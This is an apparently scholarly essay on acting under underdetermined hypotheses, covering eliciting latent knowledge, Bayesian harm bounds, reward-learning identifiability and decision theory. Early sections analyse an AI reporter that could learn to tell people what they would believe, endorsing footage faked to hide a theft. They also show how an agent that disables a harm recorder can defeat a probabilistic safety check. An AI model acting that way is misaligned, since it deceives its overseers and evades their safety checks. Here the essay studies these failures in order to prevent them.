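At least two reporters fit these answers. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would believe after seeing them.

| Case | Training answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
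|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by faked footage | None | No | Yes |

The two reporters have the same error on the training cases. If people get some of the training answers wrong, the simulator has a lower error, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the translator, and for a case in which each method would fail. In one method, a person could plan the tampering and so label the footage correctly even though it would fool other viewers. But a simulator that uses only human concepts and reasons more thoroughly than any viewer would also get these labels right. It would fail later, when a plan exploits physics that no human understands.

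The developers could also penalise complicated reporters, but with a large enough predictor this penalty favours the simulator. A translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. The dictionary can get longer as the predictor grows, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computation time was more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They left open whether a clever choice of training questions could make the time penalty work.

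These worst-case arguments about simplified predictors show that a reporter can get every training answer right and still be a simulator, but not that real training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. The arguments are enough to answer the objection about hand-coding, because the developers wrote no definition of diamond and their training answers still have two readings.

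*The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an online post, is about goal concepts that are too vague to settle new cases. Its example is an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. Someone who wants to help has to guess which modern concept would best serve the question. One commenter replied that language models have already learned what people mean, because they had to in order to predict text. That is a good reason to expect such a model to contain a usable concept of diamond. But a human simulator also needs this information to predict what people would conclude. Training has to determine whether the model uses it to give the true answer or the answer a person would believe.

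### Harm and recorded harm

The same pair of readings causes trouble for a probabilistic safety check. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the agent considers many theories of its environment, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm. A variable H equals 1 when there is harm, but this means harm that has occurred under one theory and harm that some process has recorded under another. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value.

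The paper's first bound uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. The bound holds with enough independent data, because the true theory comes to dominate all the others. The proof assumes that no two theories have the same distribution over observations, but the two theories in this pair do.

Suppose the actual-harm theory is correct and has probability 0.01, and the recorded-harm theory has 0.99. The agent is considering an action that would probably hurt someone and disable the recorder. The actual-harm theory gives a 0.9 probability of harm, and the recorded-harm theory gives 0.01. The products are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the check selects the recorded-harm theory and estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 90%. Collecting more data while the recorder works would not change this. If the two theories had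 started out equally probable, the check would have selected the correct one, so its safety here depends on the prior.

A second bound in the paper allows theories to coincide. It ranks the theories by current probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every time step. In the example, δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.0005. The actual-harm theory has probability 0.01, so it is kept, and the bound is 90%.

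Nobody knows which theory is true, so to be safe a designer has to choose a very small α, which lets in many improbable theories with high estimates of harm. The paper tests the check in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and some choices can cause an explosion. With α near 0, the check rejected almost every action, so few runs ended in an explosion but the agent also collected little reward.

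The protection can also disappear once the recorder fails. Suppose the agent takes the dangerous action, someone gets hurt, and the record shows no harm. The actual-harm theory gave that record a probability of 0.1, and the recorded-harm theory gave it 0.99. Bayes' rule therefore cuts the true theory's probability from 0.01 to about 0.001. A second unrecorded harm of the same kind cuts it to about 0.0001. If α is just under 0.0005, this is below the threshold and the check drops the true theory. The evidence distinguishes between the readings but favours the wrong one. The paper suggests that an agent could use the period before any failure, when a small enough α keeps both theories in the set. If the actual-harm theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the agent can try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

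### Values inferred from behaviour

An agent could also try to learn what people value by watching what they do, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithms look for a reward function that explains a person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that an explanation also needs a planner, the process that turns the person's rewards into choices. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes, and an observer sees only the choices that the rewards and planner produce together.

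Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs of reward function and planner explain this perfectly:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards | Tea |

An assistant that accepts the first explanation will bring tea, while one that accepts the second will bring coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Watching the person in more situations would not help, because every reward function would still have a planner that produces the observed behaviour.

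Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help much either. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so in any reasonable programming language the two take programs of nearly the same length. All three rows are also close to the simplest explanation possible, because any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and these contain little else. A believable account of a real person would have to contain more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price that person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on the price they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, on informal grounds, that a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate explanations over the true one.

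An assistant with no view about the planner also can't protect itself by being careful. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the most it can lose by choosing wrongly between tea and coffee is 2. If it flips a coin, its expected loss is 1 whether the person loves tea and hates coffee or the reverse. No choice guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy, some reward function makes the regret (the shortfall from the best policy) at least half the largest possible.

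People regularly judge each other's preferences, and they often agree. For example, nobody seriously thinks that tea drinkers hate tea and always choose what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. If its designers supplied these assumptions, an agent could use them to give the second row a very low weight.

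Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what remains undetermined once the observer knows the planner. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, which is less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Potential shaping replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

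R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The charge for leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it one step earlier. Over a whole path, only −Φ(starting state) remains, so every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount and the best plan stays the best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise states that expert behaviour identifies a reward function only up to such a potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) attributes this limit to the fact that a noisy chooser's action probabilities depend only on differences between the actions' values. Researchers can add a convention that picks one of the equivalent reward functions, but the convention is not evidence that the person has that reward function.

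Other ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. For example, a button might open door X half the time and door Y half the time. Under one reward function, X is worth 10 and Y is worth 0. Under another, the values are reversed. Walking away is worth 4 under both. Pressing the button has an expected reward of 5 under both functions, so a rational person always presses it, and watching those choices can't show which function is correct. If someone repairs the button so that it always opens door X, pressing is worth 10 under the first function and 0 under the second. If the first function is correct, an assistant that learned the second would walk away and get 4 instead of 10.

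Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the chances of moving between states have changed, you can pick any expected rewards for the available actions, and some reward function will produce them while still fitting the original behaviour. The result requires that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, as they do with the two doors. An observer who had also seen the person use a button that always opens X could rule out one of the functions. Data from several environments can therefore reduce this ambiguity, but they can't distinguish between the rows of the tea table.

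The kind of data matters too. Many developers train AI systems on people's comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. In the model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, people sometimes choose the worse of the two, and do so more often when the two are close in value. An observer can therefore infer from the error rate how much better one is than the other. With unlimited comparisons between sequences of every length, the observer could recover the reward for every possible transition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes, however, that in practice rewards learned from human feedback are only partially identified, because the comparisons cover a limited range of behaviour.

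People also act on beliefs that an observer can't see. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes results showing that a policy alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience. The beliefs become easier to infer if the observer can assume the rewards, for instance that a player in a game wants to win. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, gives the example of someone who seems to prefer staying at home but may have children to look after or no transport they can use. A planner that accepted the apparent preference might see no reason to improve the bus service.

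Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to reduce the ambiguity by modelling what human evaluators believe. They cite an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can treat their approval as approval of grasping. In the formal model, each feature of the situation contributes the strength the evaluator believes it has, multiplied by its value to the evaluator, and the rating is the sum of these contributions. The developer knows the ratings and the beliefs, and solves for the values.

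In the vault, for example, the features might be a diamond in the room and a working camera. If the evaluators always believe in both or neither, the developer can learn only the sum of the two values from their ratings. Ratings of 1 and 0 would fit evaluators who care only about the diamond or only about the camera. Footage that led them to believe in one feature without the other would let the developer distinguish these cases. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if, for instance, the evaluators' beliefs vary enough to cover all the feature combinations that can occur. The developer still needs a good model of those beliefs. They show that a less exact model can be enough and suggest building one from large pretrained AI models, but they haven't tested this.

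Watching a player choose among n actions under fixed conditions reveals at most n − 1 independent differences in reward, which cannot determine n or more unknown weights. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore looks for a reward function under which players would respond in nearly the same way as under the true one, and shows that data from one fixed pair of policies can be too little even for that. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take in a new environment under any of the world models that could explain its past behaviour.

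## Rejecting the hypothesis

The simplest way to deal with incompatible readings is to discard the hypothesis that has them. One argument for doing so is that Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis gave to what the agent then observed, and an underdetermined hypothesis may not supply one. Another is that the agent has no good reason to believe a hypothesis that would have fit almost anything it could have seen. If these claims are right, the agent should set P(h) to 0 and divide the hypothesis's probability among hypotheses that make definite predictions.

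### Scoring a hypothesis that has gaps

Many underdetermined hypotheses do have a likelihood. In the epidemic model, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 imply the same early growth, so both readings give the early case counts practically the same probability, say 0.03. If the agent puts weight w on one reading and 1 − w on the other, the likelihood is 0.03w + 0.03(1 − w) = 0.03, whatever w is. The agent can therefore update P(h) without deciding between the readings. A hypothesis whose readings differ only over what is valuable always has a likelihood too, so an agent needs a reason other than a missing likelihood to reject it.

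A hypothesis has no single likelihood when its readings disagree about the data. Diffractor and Vanessa mention a sequence in which every other bit is 0. If the even-numbered bits are always 0 and the rule leaves the odd-numbered bits open, then after 20 bits one reading might have given the observed odd-numbered bits probability 1 and another probability 0, so the likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can't apply Bayes' rule without further input.

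But the agent still has evidence about the rule. Each of the ten even-numbered bits could have refuted it, and none did. A fair coin would produce ten zeros there with probability 1 in 1,024. The agent could score the rule on these bits alone. Kosoy notes that online learning researchers already study this case as "sleeping experts", forecasters that make predictions only at certain times. Other gaps need a more general treatment. If the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a hypothesis might imply that the next one is odd without giving separate probabilities for 1 and 3. If the agent left P(h) unchanged after every observation whose probability h doesn't specify, it would be ignoring evidence.

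The complaint that a hypothesis is compatible with too much is fair against the hypothesis that anything can happen, which no observation could refute, but not against incomplete hypotheses in general. The every-other-bit rule permits 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 bits. The hypothesis that each bit comes from a fair coin permits all of them, although it is complete and gives every sequence a definite probability. An agent that rejects incomplete hypotheses would keep the fair-coin hypothesis and discard the rule, even though the data could have refuted the rule far more easily.

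### Acting as if only the rivals were true

In the payoff table with actions A, B and C, h had probability 0.8, and an agent that rejected it chose A. The agent would still choose A if h had probability 0.99, because rejecting h gives the rival k a probability of 1 however well h has predicted. With P(h) = 0.99, A is worth at most 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08, while C is worth 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 5 = 4.01 on either reading.

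Arbital describes an agent for which rejecting hypotheses goes badly wrong. Its programmers want diamonds and know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they admit only hypotheses that describe universes of classical atoms. In any such universe, a program can pick out the diamonds. The restriction rules out in advance every hypothesis in which the program couldn't find diamonds, including the true one.

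The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest classical universe that would produce them contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent comes to believe that this computer exists and tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around the computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would then do, but it wouldn't value the diamonds that people know about for their own sake.

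The problem here was that the programmers had not defined diamond in a quantum universe. Likelihoods were not missing, since quantum physics predicts the experiments very well. The common-sense response would be to accept the new physics and decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says there is no known formula for it.

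Arbital also points out that an agent behaves the same way whether it gives all quantum universes zero probability or the same utility. The agent chooses by comparing the expected utilities of its actions. A hypothesis with probability 0 adds nothing to these utilities, and a hypothesis h under which every action has utility c adds the same amount, P(h) · c, to each. In both cases, the differences between actions come only from the other hypotheses.

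Replacing every payoff under h in the table with c makes A worth 0.8c + 2, B worth 0.8c + 0.8 and C worth 0.8c + 1. A is best for any c, as it was under rejection, where the values were 10, 4 and 5. So an agent that rejects h chooses as if it didn't care what happens if h is true. (Maximin has the same effect if h has a reading on which every action is equally terrible.) Arbital describes something similar in people who feel that nothing can matter in a universe of mere atoms. They accept the physics, but their desires don't attach to anything in it.

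Giving h zero probability and giving it constant utility lead to different behavior if the gap in h later closes. Suppose that new evidence rules out r2 and leaves only r1. An agent that had treated all actions as equal under h would still have a high P(h), and it could start using the payoffs under r1. It could not do this if it had set P(h) to 0, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood, which would leave P(h) at 0.

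### A bet on every other bit

An agent has two hypotheses about a sequence of bits, the every-other-bit rule and a fair coin. It rejects the rule as incomplete, so the fair coin now has probability 1. Before each even-numbered bit, a trader offers to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 0. The agent thinks the ticket is worth 50 cents, so it sells. If the rule is true, every even-numbered bit is 0 and the agent pays out $1 each time. Over 100 tickets, it expects to make $10 but loses $40. The losses never change its beliefs, because the fair coin permits every sequence and the agent has no other hypothesis left.

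An agent that kept the rule would buy the 60-cent ticket if it gave the rule a probability above 0.2, since at exactly 0.2 the ticket is worth its price (0.2 × $1 + 0.8 × $0.50 = $0.60). If the rule is true, the agent makes 40 cents each time. It doesn't have to weight the readings or look for the worst one, because the profit is the same on all of them. It would have to choose between those methods only for a ticket on an odd-numbered bit, which at the same price gains 40 cents on some readings and loses 60 on others.

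A defender of rejection could reply that the agent should have replaced the rule with a complete hypothesis that includes it, such as "even-numbered bits are 0 and odd-numbered bits come from a fair coin". This would soon overtake the hypothesis that all the bits come from a fair coin. But whether the agent learns the rule now depends on which other hypotheses it holds. Suppose it also holds the hypothesis that odd-numbered bits are always 1 and even-numbered bits come from a fair coin, and the real sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After 20 bits, each of these two hypotheses has predicted ten bits with certainty and assigned the other ten a probability of one half each, so both have a likelihood of 1/1,024. If they started out equally probable, they are equally probable again. Bit 21 is then a 1, which makes the hypothesis that odd-numbered bits are always 1 twice as probable as its rival.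 The agent therefore gives bit 22 a chance of only about 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of being 0. The same thing happens before every later even-numbered bit, so the agent keeps turning down a ticket at 80 cents that would pay every time.

Adding the hypothesis that the bits alternate would fix this case. But the odd-numbered bits could follow a pattern too complicated for any hypothesis the agent can represent. Even Solomonoff induction, which covers every computable pattern, can fail to learn the similar rule that every second bit copies the one before.

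Kosoy proves that a forecaster can learn such rules without a likelihood for the free bits. In the proof, the forecaster sets prices for bets on the future in an imaginary market. Each incomplete hypothesis has its own gamblers, who place bets that are profitable if that hypothesis is true. The forecaster sets the prices so that the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit. Since each gambler can lose only a limited amount, none can win an unlimited amount. If the even-numbered bits were always 0 and the forecaster kept pricing the $1 ticket at 67 cents, the gamblers for the every-other-bit rule would keep buying, and their winnings would grow without limit. The price therefore has to approach $1.

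The theorem covers any countable set of incomplete hypotheses, even an infinite one. With probability 1, the forecasts approach every true hypothesis in the set, and several can be true at once. This holds even if an opponent chooses the free bits after seeing the forecasts. The theorem shows only that learning is possible in principle, because Kosoy leaves aside how much computing the forecaster would need, and the theorem doesn't limit how long learning a rule may take. It also covers only prediction, so an agent still needs a way to choose actions when the free bits matter.

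Another problem with insisting on complete hypotheses is that they will probably all be false, because an agent can't model the whole of a world larger than itself. The agent could settle for forecasting about as well as the best one, but Kosoy notes that guarantees of that kind usually cover only short-term forecasts. Diffractor and Vanessa found few comparable results for agents whose actions affect what they observe.

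### When there may be no right reading

Some philosophers think none of the readings is determinately true, so they would give almost no credence to any of them. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field 2000) discusses people before Newton who called one thing heavier than another without distinguishing mass from weight. A rock on the Moon can have more mass than a rock on Earth and still weigh less. Field concludes there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is heavier in their sense. This is different from a fact that nobody can discover, such as what is happening deep inside a particular black hole.

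Field proposes a way to assign degrees of belief to such claims. Start with an ordinary probability function P, and let DA mean that A is determinately true. The degree of belief in A is then

Q(A) = P(DA).

Suppose Sam is determinately rich with probability 0.3, determinately not rich with probability 0.2, and a borderline case with probability 0.5. The degree of belief that Sam is rich is then 0.3, and the degree of belief that Sam is not rich is 0.2. These add up to 0.5, which is 1 minus the probability that Sam is a borderline case. Someone certain that Sam is a borderline case has a degree of belief of 0 in each. But their degree of belief in "Sam is rich or Sam is not rich" is still 1, because Field retains classical logic and the whole statement is determinately true.

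An agent that took this attitude to h could be fully confident of h while giving both r1 and r2 a credence of 0. Field's view is therefore no argument against h. But the payoffs depend on the readings. If the agent multiplies each payoff by its credence in the corresponding reading, h contributes 0 to the value of every action, and the agent chooses A, just as it would after rejecting h.

Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, calls views like this "rejectionist" and illustrates the effect with a "pepple", a fruit halfway between a pear and an apple. A rejectionist gives no credence to the claim that a pepple is an apple. When working out how desirable it would be to eat an apple, the rejectionist multiplies the desirability of eating a pepple by zero, so it makes no difference whether pepples are delicious or disgusting.

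Williams also objects that rejectionism is hard to reconcile with the idea that the future is open. If it is indeterminate whether a coin now spinning in the air will land heads, a rejectionist should give no credence to either heads or tails, but almost everyone would give each about one half. The same objection applies to most predictive gaps, such as when an epidemic will peak, because later events will fill them. Rejectionism is more plausible about whether carbon-14 diamonds count as diamonds, since there may be no fact that settles the question.

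Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks what someone should do when a question has no determinate answer. A person called Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, and a person called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about Alpha's own welfare. A broker offers a deal in which Alpha pays about $100 now and Omega receives thousands. If Alpha declines, the money will pay for a party before the Cabinet. Williams assigns these utilities:

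| Action | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Decline | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha gave both columns a credence of 0 and multiplied, both actions would be worth 0, even if Omega's payment rose to millions. Omega's welfare could therefore never affect the decision. Williams considers a similarly insensitive policy of always declining, however much Omega would receive. Assuming that personal identity is what matters in survival, a self-interested person should consider Omega's welfare exactly when Omega is that person. Someone who always ignores it acts as if Omega were definitely someone else, so the policy treats indeterminate survival as death. Always investing has the opposite fault of treating indeterminate survival as definite survival. Williams acknowledges that Derek Parfit rejected the assumption about identity, and without it the argument fails.

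Williams instead develops a rule that permits an action if it is best on at least one reading. Under this rule, Alpha may invest or decline, and should choose between them at random. In the payoff table, including the contribution from k, B is best if r1 is true (8.8, against 4.2 for C and 2.0 for A), and C is best if r2 is true (4.2, against 3.6 for A and 0.8 for B). An agent that rejected h would choose A, but the rule forbids A because it is best on neither reading. So an agent can accept that h has no right reading without having to act as if h were false.

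Williams's rule also forbids some compromises. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive. The best choice is an expensive treatment if the patient is alive and no treatment if the patient is dead. The rule excludes a cheap, mediocre treatment because it is best on neither reading, though it might be a sensible hedge for a doctor who merely didn't know whether the patient was alive.

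Over a series of decisions, the rule needs a form of rejection after all. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money if Omega gets nothing. Accepting is worth 5 if Omega is Alpha and −95 if not, while refusing is worth 100 and −100. Accepting is permissible on its own because it is the best choice if Omega is not Alpha. But investing and then accepting leaves Alpha 5 worse off on both readings than declining at the start. To prevent this, Williams has the agent reject, after each action, the readings on which that action was not the best. Having invested, Alpha must go on acting as if Omega is Alpha. Alpha drops the other reading only to keep later choices consistent with earlier ones, not because of any evidence against it. Williams leaves open whether Alpha has formed a new belief or is only keeping track of past decisions.

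### When rejection is right

Rejecting an improbable hypothesis is usually harmless. Judged by averaging or maximin, the loss is at most P(h) times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. That difference is 10 in the payoff table, so rejecting a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 would lose at most 0.01, which an agent might reasonably accept to save computation. Rejection, averaging with equal weights and maximin all choose A in the table as long as P(h) is below 5/9, or about 0.56. When P(h) is 0.8, choosing A loses 2.0 judged by averaging and 2.2 judged by maximin.

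The agent can also drop the hypothesis that anything can happen whatever it does, which gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

Rejection is most clearly right when a rival hypothesis predicts equally well and doesn't have the gap. Suppose that 1,000 bits have alternated between 1 and 0. The every-other-bit rule and the hypothesis that the bits always alternate have both been right about every even-numbered bit, but the alternating hypothesis has also predicted every odd-numbered one. Keeping the every-other-bit rule as a serious competitor would only make the agent doubt the odd-numbered bits again, which the data give it no reason to do. Similarly, once doctors have measured how long patients stay infectious, epidemiologists can drop the version of their model that leaves D open.

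Even then, the agent would do better to give the incomplete hypothesis a very small probability than none. If bit 1,001 turns out to be 0, the alternating hypothesis is false, but the even-numbered bits may still always be 0. An agent that had given the incomplete hypothesis a probability of 0.001 could go back to it and keep buying tickets on the even-numbered bits.

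## Averaging over the readings

An agent that keeps h can average over its readings by giving each one a share of h's probability and maximising expected utility as usual. In the payoff table with actions A, B and C, let w be the weight on r1 and 1 − w the weight on r2.

The actions are then worth

A: 0.8 × 2(1 − w) + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 − 1.6w

B: 0.8 × 10w + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 + 8w

C: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2

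A is never best. B beats C if w is above 0.425, and C beats B if w is below it. So the agent needs only a good reason to put w on one side of 0.425, not an exact weight.

### Where the weights could come from

The least controversial way to weight the readings is by how well they fit past data. Suppose that on one reading of the every-other-bit rule the free bits are always 0, and on another they come from a fair coin. If ten free bits all turn out to be 0, the weight of the first reading relative to the second rises by a factor of 1,024. But when the readings agree on all the data, their relative weights don't change. An agent that starts with w = 0.4 then values B at 4.0 and chooses C, while one that starts with w = 0.45 values B at 4.4 and chooses B.

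The agent could instead favour simple readings, for example by halving a reading's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. If r1 and r2 are equally long, w is 1/2 and the agent chooses B. If r1 is one bit longer, w is 1/3 and the agent chooses C. A change of programming language can easily alter the difference in length by more than a bit. Enough data will usually outweigh such a difference between hypotheses that make different predictions, but no amount of data can outweigh it between readings that agree on all data. Simplicity can also favour the wrong reading, as it did with the human simulator in the vault.

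A designer could also choose the weights. This seems fine when people share enough background knowledge, as they do about whether tea drinkers like tea. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) object to choosing weights when nobody has such knowledge. They describe a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The experts disagree about the probability, and the best decision at 90% differs from the best one at 20%. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to pick 90% and act as if it were known. They admit that the alternatives, falling back on a default such as peace or planning for the worst case, are not perfectly rational either.

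Under the principle of indifference, each reading gets equal weight when the evidence favors none of them. Gilboa and colleagues test the principle on a talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites", for a listener who has never heard of either. The listener might give "all cydophines are abordites" a probability of one half. But cydophines could be a subclass of abordites, abordites could be a subclass of cydophines, the two could have no members in common, or they could be logically independent. If these four possibilities get equal weight, the claim has a probability of one quarter.

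### Splitting a reading in two

The same thing happens in the payoff table. Suppose someone points out that r2 covers two cases, r2a and r2b, which differ in a detail that affects no payoffs. The agent has learned nothing about which reading is true, but equal weights now give r1 only 1/3, so B is worth 0.8 × 10/3 + 0.8 ≈ 3.5. C is still worth 4.2, so the agent switches from B to C. If someone had split r1 in the same way instead, w would have risen to 2/3 and B's value to about 6.1.

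With real models, nobody knows which set of readings to average over. In the simulated hospital described earlier, 1,000 networks produced only 26 different lists of patients. Weighting the networks equally gives a different average from weighting the lists equally, unless every list came from the same number of networks.

Listing the readings as finely as possible doesn't help if they form a continuum. Suppose an epidemiologist knows only that the average duration of infectiousness, D, is between 2 and 10 days. Spreading the weight evenly over D gives a 50% chance that D is below 6. The recovery rate, 1/D, is between 0.1 and 0.5 per day, and spreading the weight evenly over this rate gives an 83% chance that D is below 6. The same problem arises in van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubes, where indifference over side lengths conflicts with indifference over volumes. Bradley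 (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that imprecise probabilities solve it. Liu, in *How to be indifferent*, compares the puzzle to a more general dispute over whether evidence always determines a single rational degree of belief, and argues that each side can adapt its usual arguments to defend the principle of indifference. Even if Liu is right, an agent that has to act still needs to know which quantity to spread the weight over.

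One response is to merge any readings whose payoffs are identical for every action. Filomeno, in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, discusses an axiom of this kind that John Milnor proposed in 1954. Merging would turn r2a and r2b back into r2, and the agent would choose B again. But then the agent's choice between B and C can depend on actions it would never take. Suppose we add an action D that pays 1 under r2b and 0 otherwise. D is worth at most 0.8, so the agent would never choose it, but r2a and r2b now have different payoffs and can't be merged. As a result, w falls to 1/3 and the agent chooses C.

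Filomeno thinks the axiom is right only for someone who doesn't know what the possibilities are. Someone with a definite list, such as ten chests of which one holds treasure, should be more confident that the treasure is in a larger group of chests than in a smaller one. But they should not give each chest a probability of 0.1, because they know nothing about how the treasure got there. If r1, r2a and r2b are like chests, the agent should be more confident in "r2a or r2b" than in r1. That would put w below 0.5, but not necessarily below 0.425, so the agent still can't choose between B and C.

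Weighting the readings by simplicity handles this case better. If specifying r2a or r2b takes one more bit than specifying r2, each gets half of r2's weight, and r1's weight stays the same.

### Savage's axioms

The statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world. If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility under some probability function and some utility function. *Savage's subjective expected utility model* adds that the probability function is unique, and that the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If the states are readings, an agent that satisfies the axioms therefore chooses as if it had given each reading a definite weight.

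One axiom in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* requires the ranking to be transitive and complete. Completeness means that the agent must rank one of any two acts at least as high as the other. Gilboa and colleagues would drop completeness for the cydophines, since a listener can reasonably decline to rank bets on words that mean nothing to them. Completeness is harder to drop when an agent has to choose between B and C. It will do one or the other, and a theory that leaves them unranked doesn't explain why.

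Under another axiom, the sure-thing principle, an agent comparing two acts ignores states in which they have the same consequence. Suppose that under r1 one act pays 10 and another pays 5, and that both pay the same amount under r2. The agent's preference between them should not depend on that amount. Maximin violates this principle. If both acts pay 0 under r2, both have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent. If both pay 10 under r2, the worst cases are 10 and 5, so the agent prefers the first act. Many people also violate the principle when they bet on Daniel Ellsberg's urns. Gilboa and colleagues call the principle eminently rational but would give it up, "with a heavy sigh", where a decision can't be avoided and nobody can justify a probability.

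To separate probabilities from utilities, the theorem also assumes that each consequence is worth the same in every state. This assumption fails when readings differ over values. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes a related theorem without it, in which each state has its own utility function and the value of an act is the sum of its utilities over all the states. Any probabilities can then fit the same choices. For example, with equal weights, B's 10 under r1 contributes 5 to the average and C's 4 under r2 contributes 2. A weight of 1/4 on r1 with its payoffs doubled, and 3/4 on r2 with its payoffs cut by a third, gives the same contributions. If r1 and r2 disagree about how much a diamond is worth, we can't tell from the agent's choices whether it finds r1 likely or thinks a lot is at stake under r1.

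An agent that accepts every axiom still has to find its weights, since agents with w = 0.01 and w = 0.99 can both satisfy all of them. Gilboa and colleagues compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which someone could satisfy by treating everyone badly. Their example is a person who starts out certain that smoking is harmless and never changes their mind, without violating any axiom. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude more generally that representation theorems can't justify the rule that agents should maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that a different formula might represent the same preferences and better match how the agent actually decides.

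### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's argument starts from results rather than preferences. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) presents a version with finitely many states and actions. Each action has a payoff in each state, and the agent may choose between actions at random. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. An option is admissible if no other option dominates it. The theorem is that every admissible option has the highest average payoff under some set of weights on the states.

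The proof is geometric. With two states, each option is a point whose coordinates are its two payoffs. Random mixtures fill in the lines between points, so the available options form a convex set. The points that would dominate an admissible option form another convex set, and the two sets don't overlap. A straight line can therefore separate them, and its slope gives the weights. Demski considers options worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the other two options dominates (2, 2), but a coin flip between them does, because it is worth 5.5 in both states. No weights therefore favour (2, 2).

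The theorem counts against rejection when applied to the payoff table with P(h) fixed at 0.8. A rejecting agent chooses A, but C dominates A because it is worth more on either reading of h.

But the theorem gives no reason to prefer averaging to maximin here, because maximin also chooses C, which is the best action on average for any w below 0.425. *What finite additivity can add to decision theory* proves more generally that if losses have a lower bound and probabilities need only be finitely additive, some "least favourable" weights make every minimax option (one whose largest expected loss is smallest) optimal on average. An agent could always use maximin and still satisfy Wald's condition in each decision, with different weights each time.

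A commenter on *Complete Class* made a similar point about bargaining, where an agreement can be optimal for some weights even if nobody used weights to reach it. Demski largely accepted this. Another commenter showed that some admissible options are optimal only if some state gets zero weight, so an admissible choice doesn't always take every reading into account.

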